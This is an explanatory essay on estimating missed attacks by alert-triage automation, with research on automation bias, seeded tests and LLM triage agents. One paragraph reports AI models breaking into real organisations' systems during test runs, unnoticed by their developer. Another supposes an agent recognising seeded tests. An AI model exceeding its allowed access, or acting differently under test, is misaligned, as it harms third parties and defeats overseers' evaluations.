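A reviewer who knows that all her alerts were closed can still guess that each one was closed correctly, and she would almost always be right. The prevalence effect is a second problem, since only about 0.02% of closed alerts in the SOC example are misses. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rarer, which is one cause of the effect.

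Mixing known attacks into the reviewer's queue helps with both problems and measures her accuracy. If she catches 8 of 10 known attacks and finds 4 that the software missed, the sample probably contained about 5 missed attacks. The real number would be higher if the known attacks are easier to spot than the missed ones, as they may be. If she and the software overlook the same kind of attack, she won't find those misses at all.

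Another method is to run the software in parallel before it acts, recording what it would do while analysts make the real decisions. The SOC then examines every disagreement, particularly where analysts escalated an alert that the software would have closed. If analysts miss 12% of attack-related alerts and their errors are independent of the software's, they will catch about 18 of its 20 misses. They may catch none if they tend to miss the same kinds of attack as the software.

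Parallel running also takes a lot of analyst time, because analysts still have to do all the work the software is meant to save them. Few SOCs could do this for 100,000 alerts a month, so most would probably have to use a sample. The result also applies only to the software version the SOC tested and the attacks that happened during the trial.

Sophos automatically closes more than half the cases in its managed service. Its executive Aaron Bugal told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing completed investigations. Extra checking early on is sensible for a new system, but a model update or a change in attackers' methods can also create a blind spot in the second year.

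### Working backwards from confirmed incidents

After confirming an intrusion, a SOC can list the attacker's actions, find the alerts those actions raised and check who or what closed them. If five alerts from the attack were closed before an analyst escalated the sixth, the SOC has five confirmed misses and can search for similar closures elsewhere.

This method covers only intrusions that came to light. If the software closed every alert an attacker triggered, the intrusion may never be counted, so the method tends to underestimate the miss rate. The evidence may also be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

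Both difficulties arose in a breach of the Homeland Security Information Network, which US agencies use to share sensitive but unclassified information. DiMolfetta (2026), in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*, dates the first detection to around mid-to-late May 2026. According to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026), analysts twice dismissed the alerts, and the department declared a breach only on 4 June. The attackers had meanwhile installed backdoors, stolen credential files and deleted logs. In July, investigators still didn't know whether the attackers had copied any of the network's information.

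People dismissed those alerts, as they did at Target. There seems to be no well-documented public case in which an intrusion stayed hidden because software closed or suppressed the alert. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because the victim would have to discover the intrusion, still have a record of the closure and be willing to publish it.

Figures from one security vendor suggest that software sometimes marks a threat as resolved while it is still active. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes 82,000 alerts that led to a live scan of the computer's memory. The scans found 2,600 active infections, and the computer's own security software had already marked 51% of these, or about 1,300, as "mitigated". These cases make up 1.6% of the scans, but calculating how often the "mitigated" label is wrong would require knowing how many of the 82,000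 alerts had it.

BetaNews' *Ignoring low-severity alerts risks opening the door to real threats* identifies the vendor as Intezer, which sells automated alert investigation and so benefits from showing that other tools miss threats. The Hacker News' headline claim mistakenly equates 1% of an average organisation's 450,000 yearly alerts with about 54 real threats, or one a week, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The original finding was that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity alerts, a much smaller group than 1% of all alerts.

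Even a large review of past records can miss cases. The AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the review found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April 2026. Nobody at Anthropic had known about them. *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* (Waqas, 2026) reports a fourth incident that the review had missed. These were test runs rather than closed alerts, but a SOC that searches its old closures faces the same difficulty.

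### Seeded tests

A seeded test avoids the search for rare misses by using alerts that the SOC already knows should be escalated. The team safely imitates a chosen type of attack, lets the resulting alert join the ordinary queue and checks whether it gets escalated. Someone outside the triage team keeps a list of the tests so that a seeded attack doesn't set off a real emergency response.

Suppose the software catches all 60 seeded attacks. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this happening would be:

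(1 − p)^60

If the true miss rate is 4.9%, the chance of completing 60 tests without a miss is about 5%, so a perfect result on 60 tests still allows a miss rate of up to about 5% at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss.

Running 60 seeded tests takes far less work than reviewing 12,500 randomly chosen alerts. If the software missed a fifth of attacks like those seeded, the chance of it catching all 60 would be about 1 in 650,000. But the result applies only to attacks like those. In the example where all the misses are foreign logins approved by phone, the software could catch 60 seeded attacks of other types and still miss 20% of real attack-related alerts.

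Spreading the same number of tests over more types makes the result for each type less precise. With six types and ten tests of each, a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% for any one type. The tests also need to differ within a type. A playbook gives the same answer to the same alert every time, so 60 copies of one attack count as one test.

### What airports have learned from fictional threats

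Airport security has used seeded tests on a large scale. Threat image projection (TIP) adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether TIP added it. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. A threat image projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

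However, screeners found 79% of real threats and a higher share of fictional ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90% of fictional threats probably won't detect 90% of real ones. Seeded tests are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating the true miss rate. A SOC that catches 60 out of 60 seeded attacks should treat the 5% limit on its miss rate as optimistic unless those attacks closely resemble real ones.

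Comparing individuals takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has a reliability of:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 images per screener, and 0.9 required 357. By the last half-year, the requirements had risen to 189 and 728, and no screener had seen 728 images. A SOC that gave each analyst two seeded attacks a week would have only 52 results per person after six months. It could pool the results to assess the team, but should not use each analyst's results to decide who needs retraining.

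The required numbers rose because most screeners came to score so highly that their results barely differed. They may have improved or come to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends a large image library that represents the items screeners need to find.

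TIP images are also not always realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images and found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners could learn to look for these mistakes instead of threats.

Seeded alerts can also be recognisable as tests. The test account may have an odd name, or the tests may always come from the same computer on Tuesday mornings. A classifier trained on past tests could learn to escalate anything from that computer. An LLM agent might find the calendar entry for the test and close the alert as authorised activity, which would be correct but count as a miss.

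Buser and colleagues say that TIP also can't replace covert tests. A screener who learns that no fictional threat is present may assume the bag is safe. TIP tests only how people read X-ray images, whereas a covert test can also include the search of the bag and the passenger.

Testing is of little use if nobody acts on the results. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes an official audit in which undercover investigators found serious weaknesses at US airport checkpoints. Five months later, the agency in charge had not responded to the report.

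### Failures that look like quiet

A review of closed alerts can't find an attack that never raised one. If the login service stops sending records to the SIEM, foreign logins raise no alerts, and the queue looks the same as on a day without attacks. If the missing records would have produced another 25 attack-related alerts in the monthly example, the SOC would have overlooked 45 of 125, or 36%, while the software's miss rate would still be 20%.

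This happened to Microsoft's customers from 2 September 2024, when a bug in the company's internal monitoring software began interfering with log collection. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround. Some records were permanently lost. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the affected products included Entra, which handles logins, and Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. The reports don't link the loss to any missed attack, though missing logs would make such an attack harder to discover.

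A broken parser is harder to notice. A parser is the program that sorts each log record into fields such as time, user and country. If the login service renames its "country" field, the parser may leave that field blank. The usual number of records still arrives, but the rule that looks for unfamiliar countries has no country to check.

An exclusion that covers too much can have the same effect. For example, a team might suppress alerts from a whole range of network addresses because one scanner there causes false alarms. If an intruder then gets into another computer in that range, alerts from that computer are suppressed too. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways overloaded analysts cope, and warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

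LLM agents can make missing records more dangerous. In ALERT-BENCH, the simpler agents often closed an alert when their searches found nothing. Searches of a dead log source also find nothing, so an agent can wrongly close an alert even when it came from a working source.

A SOC can catch many of these failures by checking how many records each source sends and how many of their fields are blank. If every exclusion has an expiry date, somebody has to reconsider it. In the PCQuest interview, Bugal also recommends testing whether systems keep producing useful logs under heavy load and during malicious activity.

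The most complete check is a seeded test that starts with a real action. For example, a test account could log in once a day from a server in Brazil. If no alert arrives within ten minutes, something between the login service and the queue has failed. This test quickly detects a source that has stopped sending records, but a partial loss can go unnoticed for much longer. If 1% of login records disappear at random, a daily test would take 100 days on average to detect the loss.

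## What have experiments shown about people who supervise automation?

Experiments since the early 1990s suggest that people who supervise automation catch its mistakes less reliably than organisations often expect. When automation overlooks a problem, its supervisors often overlook it too, even if they would have noticed it while doing the task by hand. Many of the classic experiments used simple flight simulators. The researchers decided when the automation would fail, so they could count every failure that people missed, which a SOC can't do in its daily work.

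### Steady automation and lapses in attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh presented what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions in a simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults. Whenever the software failed to detect a fault, the participant had to notice it and press a key.

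*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of the two experiments. The gauges showed 16 faults in every ten-minute block, each lasting ten seconds unless corrected. For some of the 24 participants, the software corrected the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, the number alternated between 14 and 9.

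The two groups were about equally good at first at noticing faults the software missed. By the second block, people with the steady software were doing significantly worse, and the gap kept growing. After the fourth block, people with the alternating software caught more than 80% of these faults, while the steady group's detection rate remained low.

People whose steady software corrected only 9 of the 16 faults in each block were not significantly better at finding its failures than people whose software corrected 14, even though they had seven failures to find instead of two. Consistency, rather than high reliability, therefore seems to have made people stop looking. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on first impressions, which suggests that people form a fixed view of a device and stop questioning it if it keeps behaving the same way.

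In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and the software's consistency no longer affected their performance. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people who also had to manage steering and fuel didn't check the gauges often enough.

The researchers also switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the first experiment. The steady group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

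Even the better software failed once every five minutes, on average. An analyst who reviews closed alerts at random might go months without seeing a miss, so we can't tell from the experiment how quickly her attention would decline. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected the same problem would occur with automation that is at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this.

### Following advice that the instruments contradict

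The 1993 experiments dealt with software that failed silently. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, also tested what happens when software gives bad advice. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a study with the same design and matching results. Eighty students kept a target centred with a joystick while also watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct.

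There were 100 events. The aid gave correct advice on 88, said nothing about six and gave wrong advice on six.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| Aid silent (6) | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| Aid wrong (6) | 3.92 wrong instructions followed (65%) | No instructions to follow |
| All events (100) | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

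The second row shows omission errors and the third shows commission errors. Nearly a quarter of the aided participants followed all six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each mistake by glancing at the gauges or map.

The aided group still did better overall. The published abstract emphasises that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this was true only when the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited the error rates as cause for alarm about cockpit design and did not mention the aid's overall benefit.

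The table gives a rough idea of how often an aid can fail before it does more harm than good. With correct advice, participants made about 0.127 more correct responses per event than they did without the aid. When the aid failed, they made about 0.52 fewer, averaging silence and wrong advice. If f is the share of events on which the aid fails, the benefit and harm are equal when:

0.127 × (1 − f) = 0.52 × f

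This gives a break-even f of about 20%, compared with 12% in the experiment. But the calculation gives every mistake equal weight. If a mistake made when the aid fails is ten times as serious as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about 2.4%. In triage, where a miss can be far more serious than a false alarm, an aid may therefore increase the number of correct decisions but leave the organisation less safe. The calculation also leaves out the likelihood that people would rely less on an aid that failed more often.

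Overestimating the aid's accuracy doesn't fully explain the errors. The aid announced 94% of events, and participants estimated that it announced only 81%, yet they still followed most of its bad advice. People who thought the aid gave more bad advice followed less of it, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka at one point reports this result backwards, writing that the people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

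Commission errors correlated more strongly (0.66) with agreeing that the aid let participants "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map. This fits one of the explanations Skitka gave Aviation Today, that people make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. But participants answered these questions after the flights, so the correlation may partly reflect how they explained their own behaviour.

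Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the correct procedure, so more instruction in it would probably not have helped much.

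### How attention explains both kinds of error

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, presents a model of attention in which a person with several tasks has to decide, mostly without thinking about it, where to look next. Each uneventful check of the automation makes the next check seem less useful, so the person shifts their attention to tasks that visibly need it. If the automation then overlooks something, the person misses it too, which is called an omission error.

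Commission errors can also result from misplaced attention, but they can happen in several ways. Suppose the triage tool recommends closing the Leeds alert because the accountant is travelling. One analyst doesn't open the door records that show her in the office. Another opens them but, already sure of the answer, doesn't take in the entry. A third reads the entry, decides that a colleague must have borrowed her card and closes the alert anyway. Someone reading a log of their searches would find only the first failure, since the other two analysts opened the right record.

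According to the review, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which also affects teams.

A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report tested 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told that they could check the automated aid's advice, and others were told that they must. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation.

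Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" had a significant effect on errors. Participants who learned about the two kinds of error still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), but that was about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those who learned only that they could check. The training didn't reduce omission errors.

The experiment on pairs tested a distracted helper, since the second student had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, and only the first could press the buttons. An analyst whose only job is to check another's decisions might do better, just as people did when watching the instruments was their only task.

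People may check automation more carefully if they have experienced its failures than if they have only heard about them. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained some participants with a diagnostic aid that occasionally failed and only told others that it could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. This gives seeded tests a second use, because analysts who sometimes find a planted mistake have a reason to keep checking.

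Automation draws attention away more in some settings than in others. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, and some found that mental workload was about the same as in manual driving.

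### When a system is silent and when it warns

People can depend on a warning system in two ways. Reliance means assuming nothing is wrong when the system is silent, and compliance means acting when it warns. An analyst relies on her alert filter when she never looks at the alerts it suppresses, and complies with it when she drops other work to investigate an alert it escalates.

Misses and false alarms should affect these two kinds of dependence differently. The table uses the earlier example of a SOC that receives 100,000 alerts a month, 100 of them attack-related, and whose software misses 20 of those 100.

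| Software | Attack-related share of closed alerts | Attack-related share of escalated alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 126 |
| Twice as many misses | 1 in 2,250 | 1 in 168 |
| Twice as many false alarms | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 251 |

If the software misses twice as many threats, the risk in the alerts it closes doubles, so the analyst should rely on it less. The alerts it escalates still deserve almost as much attention as before. If it instead raises twice as many false alarms, an escalated alert is half as likely to be real, while the risk in the closed alerts hardly changes.

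In practice, people don't keep reliance and compliance entirely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in a 2007 experiment that misses reduced only reliance, whereas false alarms reduced both. After many false alarms, people apparently conclude that the system is bad in general and also stop trusting it when it raises no alarm.

*Humans and Automation* calls over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". It identifies false alarms as a common cause of disuse. These alarms often arise because designers ignore how rare the problem is when they choose between more false alarms and more missed problems.

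Analysts in a SOC see the false alarms but rarely see the misses, so their compliance can fall quickly when false alarms increase, while their reliance stays high even if the software misses a fifth of the attacks. Skitka's participants, by contrast, had gauges that would have shown them what the aid had missed.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Reducing the number of failures can make the remaining ones harder for people to handle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. In her account, designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. These are often the hardest ones, and people now have less experience to help them.

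The people who remain usually have two jobs, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge points out that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. If designers add an alarm, somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. An organisation may automate decisions because a computer can consider more information, or work faster, than a person. But then the person can't check each decision in the same way and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

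Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which people lose when they don't practise, and knowledge of what the system is doing, which they may not have if they haven't been controlling it. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants benefited from operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

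Much of this applies to triage. Junior analysts learn what ordinary activity looks like by closing thousands of harmless alerts. If software closes those alerts, the juniors receive mostly the difficult ones, yet in a few years the SOC will need them to judge whether the software is right. However, unlike a pilot, who may have to take control within seconds, an analyst reviewing a stored alert has time to reconstruct what happened if the evidence still exists.

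### Better routine results, worse results after failure

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to test whether more automation improves performance in normal operation and worsens it when the automation fails. They ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation. The degree rises as software goes beyond collecting information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, or as it gains more authority within one of these stages.

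They then compared this ranking with rankings of how well people performed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are exactly opposite. The average tau was 0.51 for routine performance, so people and software together usually did better with more automation. It was −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and −0.29 for situation awareness, or how well people knew what was going on.

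The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and chose an action. For the Leeds login, software is still analysing when it shows the accountant's travel plans and devices side by side, but it has chosen an action when it recommends closing the alert. The analyst may then evaluate the recommendation instead of the evidence.

The evidence on breakdowns is weaker than the total of 18 experiments suggests, because few of them measured performance after a breakdown. The published test statistics imply that the −0.34 figure comes from only nine experiments. Its p-value of 0.031 comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

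Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. They would rather study complex workplaces and derive design principles from those studies. Their argument is a good reason not to apply a tau of −0.34 to a SOC, though it doesn't show that the trade-off disappears there.

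A breakdown that forces people to take over is also obvious, but when automation wrongly closes an alert, the analyst gets no sign that they need to step in.

### Is it a mistake to check rarely?

It can be sensible to check a reliable system only occasionally. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that to demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to show that a person checked the system less often than she should have. Missing a failure does not prove complacency, since even a person who divides her attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere.

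In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the broader criticism that complacency is a folk explanation investigators apply after an accident. An investigator sees that an operator missed something, concludes that he was complacent, and then presents complacency as the reason he missed it. This replaces one label with another, and no observation could disprove it, because every missed failure counts as evidence.

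The criticism is fair for many accident reports but less convincing for experiments that measure checking directly. Bahner and colleagues, for example, identified the readings a participant needed to look at to verify the aid's diagnosis, and compared them with the readings the participant actually looked at. By this measure, a person can be complacent even when the advice is right and no accident follows.

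The 1992 experiment also partly answers Moray and Inagaki. Each fault stayed visible for ten seconds, so someone who checked the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults. That could be reasonable for someone with two other tasks. But the people with alternating software caught over 80%, equivalent to checking about every 12 seconds, and their steering was not significantly worse. People in the steady group, especially those whose software overlooked 7 of every 16 faults, could probably have checked more often with little harm to their other tasks.

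However, the researchers had told everyone to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated. The steady group neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions, but this can't explain why the other group did much better with the same instructions.

For triage, a simple calculation gives a standard for how much checking is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a closed alert is a miss, d the chance that a check will reveal it, L the loss if it goes unnoticed and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if:

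p × d × L > c

In the monthly example, 1 in 4,500 closed alerts is a miss. If checking a closed alert takes five minutes and always reveals a miss, it is worthwhile only if catching a miss saves more than about 375 hours of an analyst's time (4,500 × 5 minutes). For the 2,000 doubtful closures described earlier, 15 of which were misses, the threshold is only about 11 hours. An analyst who skips checks on most routine closures may be using her time well, but she is probably complacent if she also skips most of the doubtful ones.

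Many security operations centers (SOCs) haven't measured their miss rate. Moray and Inagaki's argument gives them a reason to measure it before blaming analysts or reducing the analysts' checks.

### Doctors with AI advice

Medicine now provides some of the best evidence on whether the older findings apply to current AI, because researchers can compare professionals' judgments with known diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

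The doctors who received the altered advice scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. The training evidently didn't protect the doctors from bad advice, which agrees with the 2010 review.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. The researchers also made the model give wrong answers in half the altered group's cases. The trial measures how much harm a wrong answer does. To estimate the overall effect, a hospital would also need to know how often the model is wrong.

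A study of pathologists found a lower error rate. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their overall performance, but the study also found a 7% rate of "negative consultations", in which an expert whose first answer was correct gave a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%.

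The pathologists' 7% and the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed can't be used to compare how careful the two groups were, because the studies counted different things. A negative consultation requires the expert to have been right the first time, while Skitka counted only events where the aid was wrong. Some of the pathologists' changes may also be occasion noise, meaning they would have changed their answer on a second look even without the aid, but the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how many.

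Rosbach and colleagues also examined how far the AI's number pulled the experts towards it. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the AI's advice has a weight of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. In a related statistical model from the pathology study, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

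Rosbach and colleagues treat this as a bias called anchoring, but it could also be good judgment. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually reduces error, and the researchers acknowledge that giving independent, well-intentioned advice a weight of 0.5 would generally be rational. The weighting becomes a problem if people give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

Half the images in each round came with a time limit. Under time pressure, experts relied on the AI more. Negative consultations did not become more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a supervisor shouldn't take an analyst's confidence in her AI-assisted decisions as evidence that she checked them.

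The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with a less specialised task, in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Analysts in a SOC may likewise correct fewer wrong closures if they can accept a closure with one click but must write an explanation to reopen it.

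Supervised AI can still work very well. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast-cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each X-ray a risk score, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Screening with AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening.

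Results published in 2026 also included the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to conclude that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure.

MASAI tested radiologists and AI together, so it doesn't show how often individual radiologists accepted a wrong score. The radiologists may have shown considerable automation bias even though the combination did better than two people. The result also depended on someone reading every X-ray, including the low-risk ones. The equivalent in triage would be an analyst looking at every closed alert, which few SOCs could staff.

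### Can people lose the skill they need to check?

A 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, gave some support to Bainbridge's warning about lost skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

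The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be quite small or considerably larger.

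The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the study as evidence that AI assistance may weaken professional skills. That interpretation is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients to the two periods. After the AI arrived, doctors used it for only some patients, and those examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for known differences such as age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they didn't measure. The centres also performed more colonoscopies in total after introducing the AI, so the doctors may have been busier.

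Even if the AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth and searched less actively when it was off. That lapse in attention might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would require retraining. Testing the same doctors repeatedly after they stopped using AI could separate the two explanations.

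The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall. The lower detection rate applies only to colonoscopies without AI, and earlier randomised trials had generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI. For a centre that uses AI on most of its patients, the gain could easily outweigh the loss as long as the software is available.

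## Do security analysts rely too much on AI, or too little?

An analyst relies too much on AI when she accepts wrong advice, and too little when she rejects advice that is right. Each can be written as a rate:

- over-reliance = P(accept, given wrong advice)
- under-reliance = P(reject, given right advice)

Calculating either rate requires knowing which advice was right, so neither can be worked out just from how often analysts accept advice. Suppose an AI drafts verdicts on 100 alerts and gets 90 right. An analyst who accepts every draft has an over-reliance rate of 100% and gets 90 alerts right. A colleague who overturns ten drafts at random overturns, on average, nine right ones and one wrong one. She looks more critical, but her over-reliance rate is still 90%, and she gets only 82 alerts right.

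Evidence from working SOCs usually lacks the known right answers that Skitka's flight simulations had, and much of it consists of what analysts say about AI rather than what they do with it.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of analysts' behaviour. Two doctoral students worked as first-tier analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months. During this time, the team built an LLM agent called the SOC AI Companion to take over the repetitive parts of the job. Most of the other analysts were also students, working 10–20 hours a week.

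An analyst gives the Companion a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert. The agent looks up outside addresses in threat databases, searches the SIEM, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can read data but not change anything, so the analyst still has to close the ticket and take responsibility for the decision.

The researchers offered the Companion to experienced analysts for the last four months. Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

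Analysts mostly either took a draft nearly whole or wrote their own report. The median reuse score, which compares the words in the draft and the analyst's report regardless of their order, was 96.7%. The score was at least 95% on 59 tickets, and analysts used none of the draft's text on only 10. Even a report written from scratch scores around 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and devices.

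An analyst can reuse most of a draft and still disagree with its conclusion. Changing "uncertain" to "benign" affects one word in a long report, so it barely lowers the reuse score. Analysts kept at least some of the text on 91% of tickets, but shared the draft's verdict on only 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. On the 34 tickets where they didn't keep the recommendation, they changed the recommended action to "no action", but median reuse was still 94.2%.

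### Why analysts wanted screenshots

At first the analysts hardly used the Companion, which is a fairly clear case of under-reliance. They normally attached screenshots from their security tools to a report, but the Companion gave the same results in text form. Although the text was correct, the analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand.

On 28 May, the researchers made the Companion attach a screenshot of each lookup. The language model could produce text but not images, so analysts could see that a result was real without repeating the search. Use then grew, and in the last four weeks analysts put 47.9% of the SOC's tickets through the Companion. They kept at least one of its screenshots on 90% of the tickets handled after the change.

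Median reuse was 50.0% before the change and 96.7% after it, but only three tickets predate the change, so this comparison is nearly worthless. The rise in use is better evidence, because the analysts could have used the Companion during the four weeks before the change but mostly didn't. However, the rise may also be partly due to the analysts becoming familiar with the system and the researchers revising its default instructions in July.

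Median reuse also varied with the instructions, from 69.8% on the 38 tickets that used the original ones to 94.2% on 15 that used the revised ones and 98.2% on 55 that used instructions analysts had written themselves. The revision changed only the report's layout, so reuse seems to depend partly on whether a draft looks the way an analyst wants, which has little to do with whether the verdict is right. But analysts chose which instructions to use, so differences between people or tickets may explain some of the gap.

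A screenshot proves that a lookup returned a certain result, but not that the agent looked in the right place. If the Companion searched the wrong hour for the Leeds accountant's logins, the screenshot of an empty result would still be genuine, and an analyst might find it more convincing than a written statement of the same result.

### The benign drafts that nobody overturned

The table compares the Companion's verdicts with the analysts'. Some of its cells follow from other published counts.

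| Draft verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

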